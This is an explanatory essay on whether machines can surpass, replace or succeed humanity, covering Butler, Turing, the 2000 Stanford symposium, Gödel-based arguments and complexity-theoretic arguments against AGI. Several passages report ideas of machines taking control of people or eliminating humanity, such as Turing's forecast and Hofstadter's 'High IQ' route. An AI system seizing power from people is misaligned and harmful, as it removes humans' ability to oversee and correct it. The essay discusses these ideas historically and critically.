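# Will machines surpass and replace humanity? The argument that they will not, and the argument that successors might be better

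## What it means to surpass, to replace and to succeed humanity

Before computers existed, people were already asking whether machines would surpass humans and then replace them. Some scholars hold that computers will never surpass human intelligence and so will never replace people. Others expect machines to do both, and a few of them think these successors might be better than we are.

The argument is easy to lose track of because it usually combines several claims. In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) complained of a mythology in which computers will inevitably become "smarter and better than us and will take over from us". Being smarter is a matter of ability, taking over is a matter of power, and being "better" may be a moral judgement. A person can accept any one of these claims and deny the rest, so it helps to ask separately whether machines can surpass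 people, whether they would then replace people, and whether this replacement would be good or bad.

### Three questions and how the answers combine

Machines would surpass people, in the sense that matters here, if they did better than the most capable people at nearly every task that takes thought. Doing better at one task isn't enough. Pocket calculators beat everyone at arithmetic half a century ago, and nobody concluded that machines had overtaken humanity. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes the usual distinction between narrow AI, which does the one job its makers designed it for (a chess program can't solve algebra problems), and artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a single system that can do most or all of those jobs and so match a human being. Rapaport also cites a colleague, Stuart Shapiro, who remarked that human intelligence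 covers a range and an AGI has only to fall within it. To surpass people, a machine would have to be above the top of that range, and a superintelligence would be far above it.

Researchers use benchmarks to measure a system's abilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, such as a thousand exam questions with known answers, or a list of faults in real software with tests that show whether a repair works. Researchers run the system on every task and report the share it gets right. If they also give the tasks to people, they can say whether the machine did better than the average person or better than the best expert, which are very different achievements. A single benchmark can show that a machine surpasses people at one kind of task. To show that machines surpass people in general, researchers would need a great many benchmarks, and some reason to think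 that the tasks people know how to mark are a fair sample of the tasks that take thought.

Replacing people is a vaguer idea than surpassing them. Machines could take over the work that people do, or the power to decide what happens, or they could remain after humans are gone. One of these can happen without the others. Tractors, for example, took over the work of farm horses, but there are still horses. A successor is an artificial being, or a population of them, that takes humanity's place in one of these ways. Machines could also replace people without surpassing them. An employer may prefer a machine that does a job somewhat worse than a person if it costs a hundredth as much, and a government might hand decisions to a system that makes them badly.

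Whether replacement would be good depends partly on whose lives count. On some views, it could be bad for the people replaced and still leave the world better off, if the successors' lives also count and go well. A person can judge whether replacement would be good without thinking it likely, so most combinations of answers to those two questions are possible.

| Can machines surpass people? | Would they replace people? | Would replacement be good? | Where this leaves someone who believes it |
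|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hoping to bring successors about |
| Yes | Yes | No | Wanting to stop the machines or control them |
| Yes | No | Either answer | Expecting to live alongside smarter machines |
| No | Yes | No | Fearing that people will give way to inferior minds |
| No | No | Yes | Regretting a loss |
| No | No | No | Relieved |

The regretful combination is the view that artificial successors would be wiser and happier than people but can never exist. It gets the least attention, because sceptics usually offer their conclusion as reassurance. People who hold this view would see that conclusion as bad news, since something of great value will be missing from the future. Mark Humphrys (1997) comes close to it in his talk *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen*. Humphrys, a computer scientist, said he was interested in robot "animals" because he hoped they would lead to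 artificial humans, and then predicted that artificial humans might never arrive. He didn't claim that they would be better than us, but the failure he forecast was plainly a disappointment to him.

### How strong is the claim that machines will not overtake us?

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, took the sceptical view in a 2009 interview with *New Scientist*. He described AI as fine engineering that helps people model living things but will not replace them. He said the intelligence belonged to the person who wrote the program. He also said that people merely assume the mind is a kind of computation, and that a mind could be entirely physical and still be impossible for a computer to recreate.

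Sharkey said that he saw no evidence of machine minds and that such minds *might* be out of reach, which is a weaker claim than saying they are impossible. "Machines will never overtake us" can mean at least five things, and an argument for one of them often does not support the others.

The strongest version of the argument that machines will not surpass people is that logic, mathematics or physics makes it impossible in principle. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue this in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe* gives their core argument as the claim that AGI is "for mathematical reasons impossible". Rapaport replies that they have shown only a practical impossibility, and only for the mathematical techniques in use today. If Rapaport is right, the book supports a much weaker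 conclusion than its title states.

A less ambitious sceptic accepts that no law forbids such machines but holds that they are impossible in practice, beyond anything people could build, measure or compute. The title of Humphrys's talk nearly defines this position. He argued that human intelligence grows out of a culture, and that a culture needs a large population of similar creatures living together. Engineers might progress from artificial insects to artificial dogs, but the project would fail at about the stage of *Homo erectus*, because nobody could make millions of robots and find room on an already full planet for them to develop their own societies and languages. Humphrys assumed that machines would have to develop their own culture, and did not consider that they might absorb ours from large amounts of text.

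In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more formal argument. They offer a proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, which means roughly that the computing required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could finish. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points to a gap in the proof. The claim is about learning from examples of situations and the human behaviour that goes with them, but the proof lets the examples follow any pattern that a computer could efficiently generate. Learning can be intractable across all those patterns and still be manageable for the ones human behaviour follows, so applying the result to human behaviour requires a separate argument. Guerzhoy doesn't claim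 to have shown that the problem is tractable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

Other people doubt only the present methods, such as the one engineers use to make large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Engineers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into pieces, each a word or part of a word. They feed these to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every piece that might come next. The training software then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that did come next. The penalty is about 2.3 if that probability was one in ten, and about 0.7 if it was one in two. The software shifts all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and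 repeats the process through trillions of pieces of text.

The result is good at continuing documents but not yet much use for anything else, so the engineers then train it for tasks. They give it worked examples of good answers. They also let it produce its own answers, which people or automatic checks grade, for example on whether a program runs or a sum is right, and they adjust the numbers to make highly graded answers more likely. No one writes down the rules by which the finished model answers a question. This makes Sharkey's remark about the programmer harder to apply than it was in 2009, because the engineers designed the training but often can't say how the model arrives at its answers.

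Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that this approach won't lead to human-level intelligence. Brown University (2026) reports that he dismissed the industry's confidence in it as "complete BS". LeCun wants machines with a "world model", which predicts the results of actions and so can be used for planning. Engineers would train it on images, video, audio and scientific data instead of large amounts of text. His doubts are about the method, and they don't imply that human-level intelligence is far off. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars, and a better method could in principle arrive next year.

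Others object mainly to the timetable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told IEEE Spectrum, in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, that it would take "well over 100 years" and maybe many hundred. He said this while he was chairman of Rethink Robotics, which closed in 2018. The magazine had asked about computers as capable as the brain, but Brooks answered about machines recognisably as intelligent *and as conscious* as people. A machine that outdid everyone at every intellectual task could still fail his test if it wasn't conscious.

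A machine that surpassed people tomorrow would refute Landgrebe and Smith, Humphrys and, leaving consciousness aside, Brooks. It would also refute LeCun if it were a language model. It would not refute Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, who accepts that machines will be smarter than people in many ways but denies that they will replace them. His argument was part of a debate at Stanford in 2000, which already had a long history.

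### Butler, Turing and Moravec

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. "Cellarius", the name given as its author, was Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer and later a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machinery. He argued that machines, from the lever to the great steamships, had developed far faster than any animal, and that their usefulness to people shaped them as natural selection shapes living things. He asked what creature would follow humanity as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

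Butler expected the machines to be better than us in character as well as power, free of envy, greed and guilt. People would become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be more comfortable than in their present wild state. The machines would have reason to be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. Butler allowed that they might one day reproduce without help, though he could hardly imagine how. Yet he ended by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

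It is hard to tell how much of the letter Butler meant, since it is at least half a joke, but he kept the three questions separate. In the letter, machines surpass people and become supreme, while people go on existing. These successors are morally superior, but Butler says that anyone who wishes their own species well should still fight them.

Alan Turing took up the subject nearly ninety years later, when working computers existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, the novel Butler had developed from his letter. People would still have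 plenty to do, if only in trying to understand what the machines were telling them. Like Butler, Turing predicted that humans would lose power but did not mention extinction.

I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, later added the idea that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the joke about successors into a serious hope. In *Mind Children* (1988) and later books, he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who would in time inherit its place as children do.

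### The Stanford symposium of April 2000

In 1999 Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each published a book forecasting that machines would outdo people within the coming century. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised a debate on their claims at Stanford University on 1 April 2000, titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The announcement, which the Foresight Institute reprinted in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, described the forecast as one in which computers would outstrip us "intellectually and spiritually". *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a report for the Ceptual Institute, put the crowd at 700 to 800. Another audience member, csy, wrote in *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* that those who couldn't get into the hall watched by video in a packed overflow room.

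Hofstadter said he had deliberately invited nobody who believed that intelligence needs a biological brain, because he didn't want another argument about whether machines could be conscious. No one on the panel thought intelligent machines were impossible, but that reflects whom he invited and is no evidence about expert opinion.

The speakers disagreed about timing. Kurzweil had predicted in his book that machines would reach human level in 2029. At Stanford, according to notes by Craig Kaplan that the Ceptual Institute published in *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), he predicted that by 2050 a thousand dollars would buy as much computing power as all the human brains on earth. He argued that when one technology reaches its limits another takes over, as transistors had taken over from vacuum tubes. Moravec reckoned that the robots of the time, running at about a billion instructions per second,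 had the intelligence of a guppy. He expected robots to match a lizard, then a mouse, and to reason abstractly in perhaps thirty or forty years.

John Holland, who had invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a kind of artificial evolution), objected that hardware might double in power every eighteen months, but software was improving far more slowly. The problems a lizard solves are much more complicated than chess. Researchers understood little about intelligence, and Holland compared the field to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without getting far because the theory wasn't good enough.

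John Koza, known for genetic programming, estimated that the brain has about 10¹² connections, each able to act about a thousand times a second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations for every second of thought. His programs had begun to match human results on small problems only when he gave them between one and three of these "brain-seconds", and at the time a single brain-second could occupy an ordinary computer for months. On these figures, a machine that could match a whole human life of thinking looks very far off. Kurzweil had a good answer to this. Once a program has learned something, it can be copied without limit, so the learning has to be done only once, whereas every human child has to start again.

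Years later, in remarks on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil recalled that about 80 per cent of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that AGI would come but thought it would take a hundred years.

Kelly examined the title word by word and later put the result on his website, The Technium, as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. He objected mainly to "replace". He argued that new species seldom push out old ones; they mostly find their own niches, and most extinctions have other causes, such as comets and changes of climate. He thought machine minds would likewise be strange to us, more like artificial aliens than artificial people, and would mostly do what people don't want to do. He again used the example of the calculator, which is superior at arithmetic but which no one envies. This argument works well for machines that each do one thing, but less obviously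 for a machine that can do everything people do, because such a machine would be moving into an occupied niche. Kelly's remark about 2100 is weaker. He counted about 400 generations since the founding of Jericho and said that to end now would be the shortest run of any species in history, but civilised humans are not a species, and *Homo sapiens* is far older than its cities.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the only speaker who was openly afraid. He worried that engineered diseases, self-copying nanomachines and superintelligent robots would depend mainly on knowledge, which spreads, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large teams. He proposed that researchers stop developing these technologies altogether, which he called "relinquishment". Moravec replied that technology so easy to develop could not be stopped. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology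 researcher, added that bad actors would get it anyway and that it could save lives.

Hofstadter distinguished a "High IQ" route to disaster, in which intelligent machines take over and perhaps eliminate humanity, from a "Low IQ" route, in which nanomachines copy themselves out of control and turn everything into grey goo. The goo would kill everyone, but it would not have surpassed humanity, and it would be odd to call it a successor.

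Some of the doubters missing from Stanford spoke at another event that year, which Scientific American covered in *Artificial Intelligentsia*. The computer scientist David Gelernter argued there that no machine would be intelligent until it could mimic the whole of mental life, including emotions and dreams. Raj Reddy, the founder of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, didn't believe society would be willing to invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. By 2026, going by LeCun's complaint in the Brown University report, investors had put hundreds of billions into an industry that was counting on language models to reach the human level.

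## Two theorems said to bar machines from matching the human mind

Most doubts about machine intelligence rest on experience, such as the poor results of earlier projects, but two arguments rest on mathematics. The older one starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and its supporters conclude that no computer can do everything a mind can do. The other dates from 2024 and concerns how long it would take to train a machine to behave like a person. Critics of both arguments say that neither theorem implies anything about human minds without a further premise, which they consider doubtful.

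### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a fixed list of starting statements, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so precise that a computer can check any proof without understanding it. The system is consistent if its rules never lead to both a statement and its denial. Under the usual rules of logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove even that 2 + 2 = 5.

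Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for every consistent formal system containing the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers, there is a true statement about whole numbers that the system can't prove.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that claims about what the system can prove become claims about numbers, which the system can express. He then constructed a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". Suppose G did have a proof. A computer could check it step by step, and the system can reproduce any such check as arithmetic, so the system would also prove that G has a proof. It would then have proved both G and its denial, and so be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof and is therefore true. Adding G to the axioms makes G provable, but the enlarged system has a new Gödel statement of its own.

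Much of the later debate concerns the condition "if the system is consistent". Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency. The system can reproduce the reasoning in the last paragraph, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could prove G, which we have just seen it can't.

### Lucas's argument

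The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine works by a finite set of definite rules, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement, which the machine can't produce as true.
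3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this statement is true.
4. So for any machine that anyone proposes as a model of the mind, there is something a mind can do and the machine can't. No machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas thought of this as a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a particular machine, and Lucas then finds its Gödel statement. If the mechanist adds that statement to the machine's axioms, the result is a different machine with a different Gödel statement, and Lucas wins again. The mechanist might build in Gödel's procedure, so that the machine keeps adding Gödel statements. But this endless list still comes from a finite rule, so a person can apply Gödel's method to the machine with that rule included.

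C. H. Whiteley replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that he didn't believe "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. His counterexample is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. Lucas has a blind spot that other people don't share, but they have blind spots of their own, so it would be odd to conclude that he has a different and lesser kind of mind.

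### Can people see that they are consistent?

The weakest premise is that a person can see that the Gödel statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that conditional too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this point in *Minds and Machines* (1960). The person therefore has an advantage only if they know that the system is consistent.

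People plausibly do know that the arithmetic taught in textbooks is consistent. They understand what the axioms mean and believe that they are true, and truths can't contradict each other. But a formal system equivalent to everything a human mind can do in mathematics would be enormous, and nobody has ever seen its axioms. Even a small addition to a familiar system can make its consistency hard to establish. One example is ordinary arithmetic with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, added as an axiom. If the conjecture has a counterexample, a calculation in ordinary arithmetic can refute it, and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If there is no counterexample, the enlarged system is consistent. So nobody can know that this system is consistent, or that its Gödel statement is true, without first settling Goldbach's conjecture.

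Experts have also been wrong about systems they had examined closely. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic on axioms he took to be plain truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas saw the difficulty and spent much of his paper on it. He reports that Putnam had suggested to him in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Gödel's theorem does not limit an inconsistent machine, because such a machine can produce every statement, including G. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are slips, like the occasional malfunction of a machine, and that people drop them when they notice them. Unlike an inconsistent machine, people are also unwilling to assert just any statement. He added that we have to assume our own consistency in order to think at all.

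The point about slips is fair, but correcting contradictions as they turn up doesn't let someone see that none are left. Having to assume something is also different from seeing that it is true.

Besides, a machine can correct itself too. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally adopts unproved conjectures and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas replied that the machine would still be following rules, and that Gödel's method would work on those rules as on any others. This isn't quite right. In 1965 Putnam studied machines that may replace their answer to each question any finite number of times. He showed that the answers such a machine finally settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system. An observer can never be sure that the machine has finished revising, but the same is true of mathematicians. So the premise that a machine's results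 always match a formal system also has an exception.

### Penrose's version

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and rebuilt it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He was less interested in contests between one person and one machine than in what mathematicians as a community can establish beyond doubt. The main argument of the 1994 book runs roughly as follows:

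1. Suppose that the methods by which mathematicians establish truths are equivalent to some formal system F.
2. Mathematicians know that their methods are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths.
3. If they also knew that F was equivalent to their methods, they would know that F was sound and therefore consistent, and they could establish F's Gödel statement.
4. F can't prove its own Gödel statement, so F would not be equivalent to their methods after all.
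5. So mathematicians don't establish truths by any procedure that they could know to be sound.

Penrose recognised that this conclusion still allows that some formal system might match what mathematicians do, but that nobody could identify it or tell that it was sound. Putnam made a similar point in his review of the book, arguing that a program that simulated a mathematician might be far too complicated for anyone to survey.

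Penrose replied that it was implausible for natural selection to have produced an incomprehensibly complicated procedure for doing abstract mathematics, because abstract mathematics was of no use to our ancestors. This is not very persuasive, since the ability could be a by-product of more general abilities that were useful. He also argued that if engineers made robot mathematicians through a learning process, they would know the process and could apply Gödel's method to the result. Language models are a fair test of that idea. Their engineers know the training procedure and have a record of every number in the finished network, but this gives them no assurance that the mathematics it produces is free of contradictions.

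He also offered a second argument, which doesn't require knowing which system F is. Suppose that I am F. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, the system formed by adding "I am F" to F. The Gödel statement for F′ must then be true. I inferred this from the supposition that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it too. But by Gödel's theorem it can't, so I am not F.

Penrose had derived a contradiction from two assumptions, that he was F and that he knew he was sound, and he rejected the first. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) by showing that the second can produce a contradiction on its own. Imagine a person who accepts the logical consequences of her beliefs, knows what she believes, and is certain that she is consistent. Let H be the statement "she does not believe H". She can reason that if she believed H, she would know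 that she believed it, and she would also believe that she didn't. That would make her inconsistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But this conclusion is H itself, so she now believes H and is inconsistent after all. Nothing in this reasoning depends on whether she is a machine.

Penrose replied in 1996 that the paradox comes from letting the beliefs in question range too widely, and he proposed confining them to statements of the form "this calculation never stops". The Gödel statement for a computer can take that form, while H need not take it if the believer isn't a computer, so the restriction may well remove the paradox. Even then, his argument shows at most that either mathematicians are not computers or they lack the certainty about their own soundness that he credits them with, and he gives no independent reason to choose the first. Gödel reached a similar conclusion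 in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in number theory that people can never solve. He hoped for the first but didn't claim to have proved it.

Solomon Feferman, a leading logician, reviewed the book in the same 1995 debate and found a series of technical errors in its logic. Penrose accepted many of the corrections but said that they left his main argument intact. That seems right, but Feferman had a more damaging objection. He argued that mathematicians don't work by mechanically deriving consequences from fixed axioms, so it is unclear what it would mean for a formal system to be equivalent to them. Feferman himself found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

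### What machine-made proofs add

By late 2026 AI systems had proved many theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 2022 his distant "dream task" was an AI that could fill in and verify the details of proofs he had already found. He had not imagined that AI models would "find the proofs themselves" within five years.

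This doesn't refute Lucas. Engineers usually have these proofs checked in Lean, which is a single fixed formal system, so a machine can produce any proof that Lean accepts without contradicting Gödel's theorem. A machine could prove every theorem ever published and still have a Gödel statement. Lucas had already granted that machines might be far better than people at producing truths of arithmetic.

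The successes make it harder to believe that following Gödel's reasoning takes special human insight. Computers could follow it long before language models. Natarajan Shankar used one to check a proof of the first incompleteness theorem in 1986, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for the second in 2013. A computer can also prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent if it starts from stronger axioms about sets. People do much the same when they appeal to their understanding of the numbers. Nobody has shown that either people or computers can prove the consistency of a system that covers everything they can prove.

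A language model by itself looks more like Putnam's inconsistent machine, since it makes mistakes and sometimes contradicts itself. Engineers get reliable mathematics by pairing it with a strict checking program that rejects its bad guesses. Mathematicians work in a similar way, starting from hunches and relying on referees to catch errors.

If the Gödel argument succeeded, it would support the strongest grade of the sceptical claim, impossibility in principle, which no faster hardware or better training could overcome. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, it would refute "strong artificial intelligence", the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as people. But it would rule out only a computer that matched the mind *completely*. Turing objected that each human victory would be a petty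 triumph over one machine, and Lucas replied that he was not asking "whether machines or minds are superior", only whether they are the same. He accepted that a machine might beat people in nearly all respects. Such a machine would have surpassed us in the sense that matters for the future, and it could take over our work and power without being able to prove its own Gödel statement.

The argument also applies only to computers. Penrose believes that the brain uses physical processes no computer can simulate, so it may be possible to build some other device that uses them too. Lucas went further and allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might answer the Gödel question correctly, but said that it would then "cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". Such an artificial mind could still be humanity's successor, even if Lucas would not call it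 a machine.

### The problem of learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues base their argument on how long computation takes. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² for a problem of size n. They call a problem intractable if no fast method solves it. Even when n is only 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, which a modern processor completes in a fraction of a second, while a method that takes 2ⁿ steps would take about 40 trillion years on a computer doing a billion steps a second.

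To show that a problem is intractable, researchers usually compare it with the class of problems called NP, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, given the whole network of friendships. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way of finding one that is much faster than trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. Nearly all experts believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

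Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from data. They are generous to her. She has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will invent. Her data consist of pairs, each a situation s and something a person did in it, and she draws them from a probability distribution D. Given D and a size limit K, she must find a program A, with a description no longer than K, that satisfies

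Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s, and n measures the size of the situations. The fraction on the right is how often a random guess would pass. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, guessing works 1 per cent of the time, and A has to beat 1 per cent by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations grow, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem, which they name AI-by-Learning, is intractable. The theorem is more striking because this is a very low standard for human-level AI.

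The proof is a reduction, which turns a problem already known to be hard into the new one. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara studied in 2022. You receive samples, each a string of n zeros and ones labelled 0 or 1. You are promised that either some short program predicts the label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to work out which.

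Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could feed it these samples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. If a perfect short program existed, her method would produce a program that beat chance, and she could confirm this on fresh samples. If none existed, its output would do no better than chance. She could therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara had shown to be NP-hard. Because Hirahara's proof uses random choices, the theorem strictly needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Most experts also accept this assumption, which is that no fast method can solve every NP problem, even by making random choices.

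### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy's objection is again that the proof doesn't confine D to human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, he replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "ImageNet labels". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. The replacement changes nothing in the mathematics, so the proof would also show that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. It would show the same for the trivial task of learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

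The proof does establish that no learning method works quickly on *every* distribution. Researchers have known for decades that some simple rules are unlearnable. For example, a label produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input beyond recognition, is easy to compute but practically impossible to learn from examples. But human behaviour, unlike the output of a hash function, has a great deal of structure. A learning method can have built-in leanings that suit that structure, as the network that learned ImageNet had leanings that suited photographs.

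Van Rooij and colleagues say that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than the real one, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring a method that works for any distribution.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out algorithms by hand, so perhaps human behaviour includes arbitrary computations, some of them unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts this. Human working memory is small, and people doing long calculations write down the intermediate steps, which would make the calculations easier to learn if the steps were in the data. Most of the algorithms people carry out are also well known, and code for them may be in the data too. One can always find some human behaviour that a machine couldn't learn to predict, such as messages in an unbreakable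 cipher with a secret key, but a machine could be intelligent without predicting those.

A child learns to behave like a person after seeing a modest number of situations and how people respond to them. Evolution has shaped the child's brain for this task, but that brain is itself a learning method with the right biases, so at least one such method can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. Engineers may never find another, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to fail.

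The debate has changed little since. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, for instance that a task is uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable, and uses this proof as an example of how stating an argument formally can expose a flaw. Some cognitive scientists still cite the theorem as an established result.

### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

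In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation, found by their AI systems, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a standard assumption in the theory of intractability. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, one of the hardest problems in NP. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition mentions three of them, as in "x is true or y is false or z is true", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. A month after the two refutations, Cook (2026) reported a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

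This does not refute the assumption behind van Rooij and colleagues' intractability theorem, which is only that NP-hard problems have no fast method. P versus NP remains open. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's method grows in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n), which is slower than n but still far too quick for the method to count as fast. The method also gives no new results for many other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman's search for the shortest tour.

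The new method is no help in practice. Stefan Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the best version is a plain search through every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer's memory could hold.

The refutation might lower confidence in P ≠ NP a little. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) says one reason to believe P ≠ NP is that many people have looked for fast methods and failed, but people had also looked for ways around the Exponential Time Hypothesis before the refutation. The post also gives a better reason, which the refutation leaves intact. A fast method for one NP-hard problem would give fast methods for all of NP, and that seems too good to be true. There is also evidence in the other direction. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Computational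 Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes as the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and the result was what people who believe in hardness expected.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would do little to support the sceptics' case. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP, but he writes in Computational Complexity that this could coexist with neural networks "that work just fine on the problems we actually care about". NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Engineers routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems because the instances they meet have structure that a good program can exploit, and Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour has structure too.

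If someone did repair the intractability theorem, it would show only that the task is impossible in practice, a weaker claim than Gödel's theorem would support. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group's *AI and ML* quotes the paper's wording as "possible in principle but provably infeasible". The theorem would also concern machines that learn from examples to behave as people do. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be at best a "decoy", which looks like human thought without being it. But a machine doesn't have to resemble us to surpass us. A program could prove theorems better than mathematicians do and still fail Dr Ingenia's test because its methods were ones no mathematician would use.

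## The argument that human intelligence is too complex to model

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like machine is possible in principle, but Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do not. Landgrebe is a doctor and biochemist who founded a German AI company, and Smith is a philosopher known for his work on ontology, the study of what kinds of things exist. They expect a great deal from AI that does one job at a time, but in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* they deny that anyone will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. Unlike Penrose, they think the brain works by ordinary physics. But they think it is too complex for anyone to use the laws of physics to model it.

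### The premises

An early version of the argument was about conversation. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, reasoned that there can be no mathematical models of how people behave in dialogue, and so no programs that implement such models. Since a machine with general intelligence would have to be able to converse as people do, there can be no such machine. Their book extends this reasoning to human intelligence as a whole:

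1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can build a mathematical model of a complex system that predicts its behaviour well enough to reproduce it.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. The only way to engineer a machine as intelligent as a person is to reproduce the human system in software.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

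Landgrebe and Smith's revised and expanded second edition (2025) has the same core argument. They defended that argument against newer objections in an October 2026 essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

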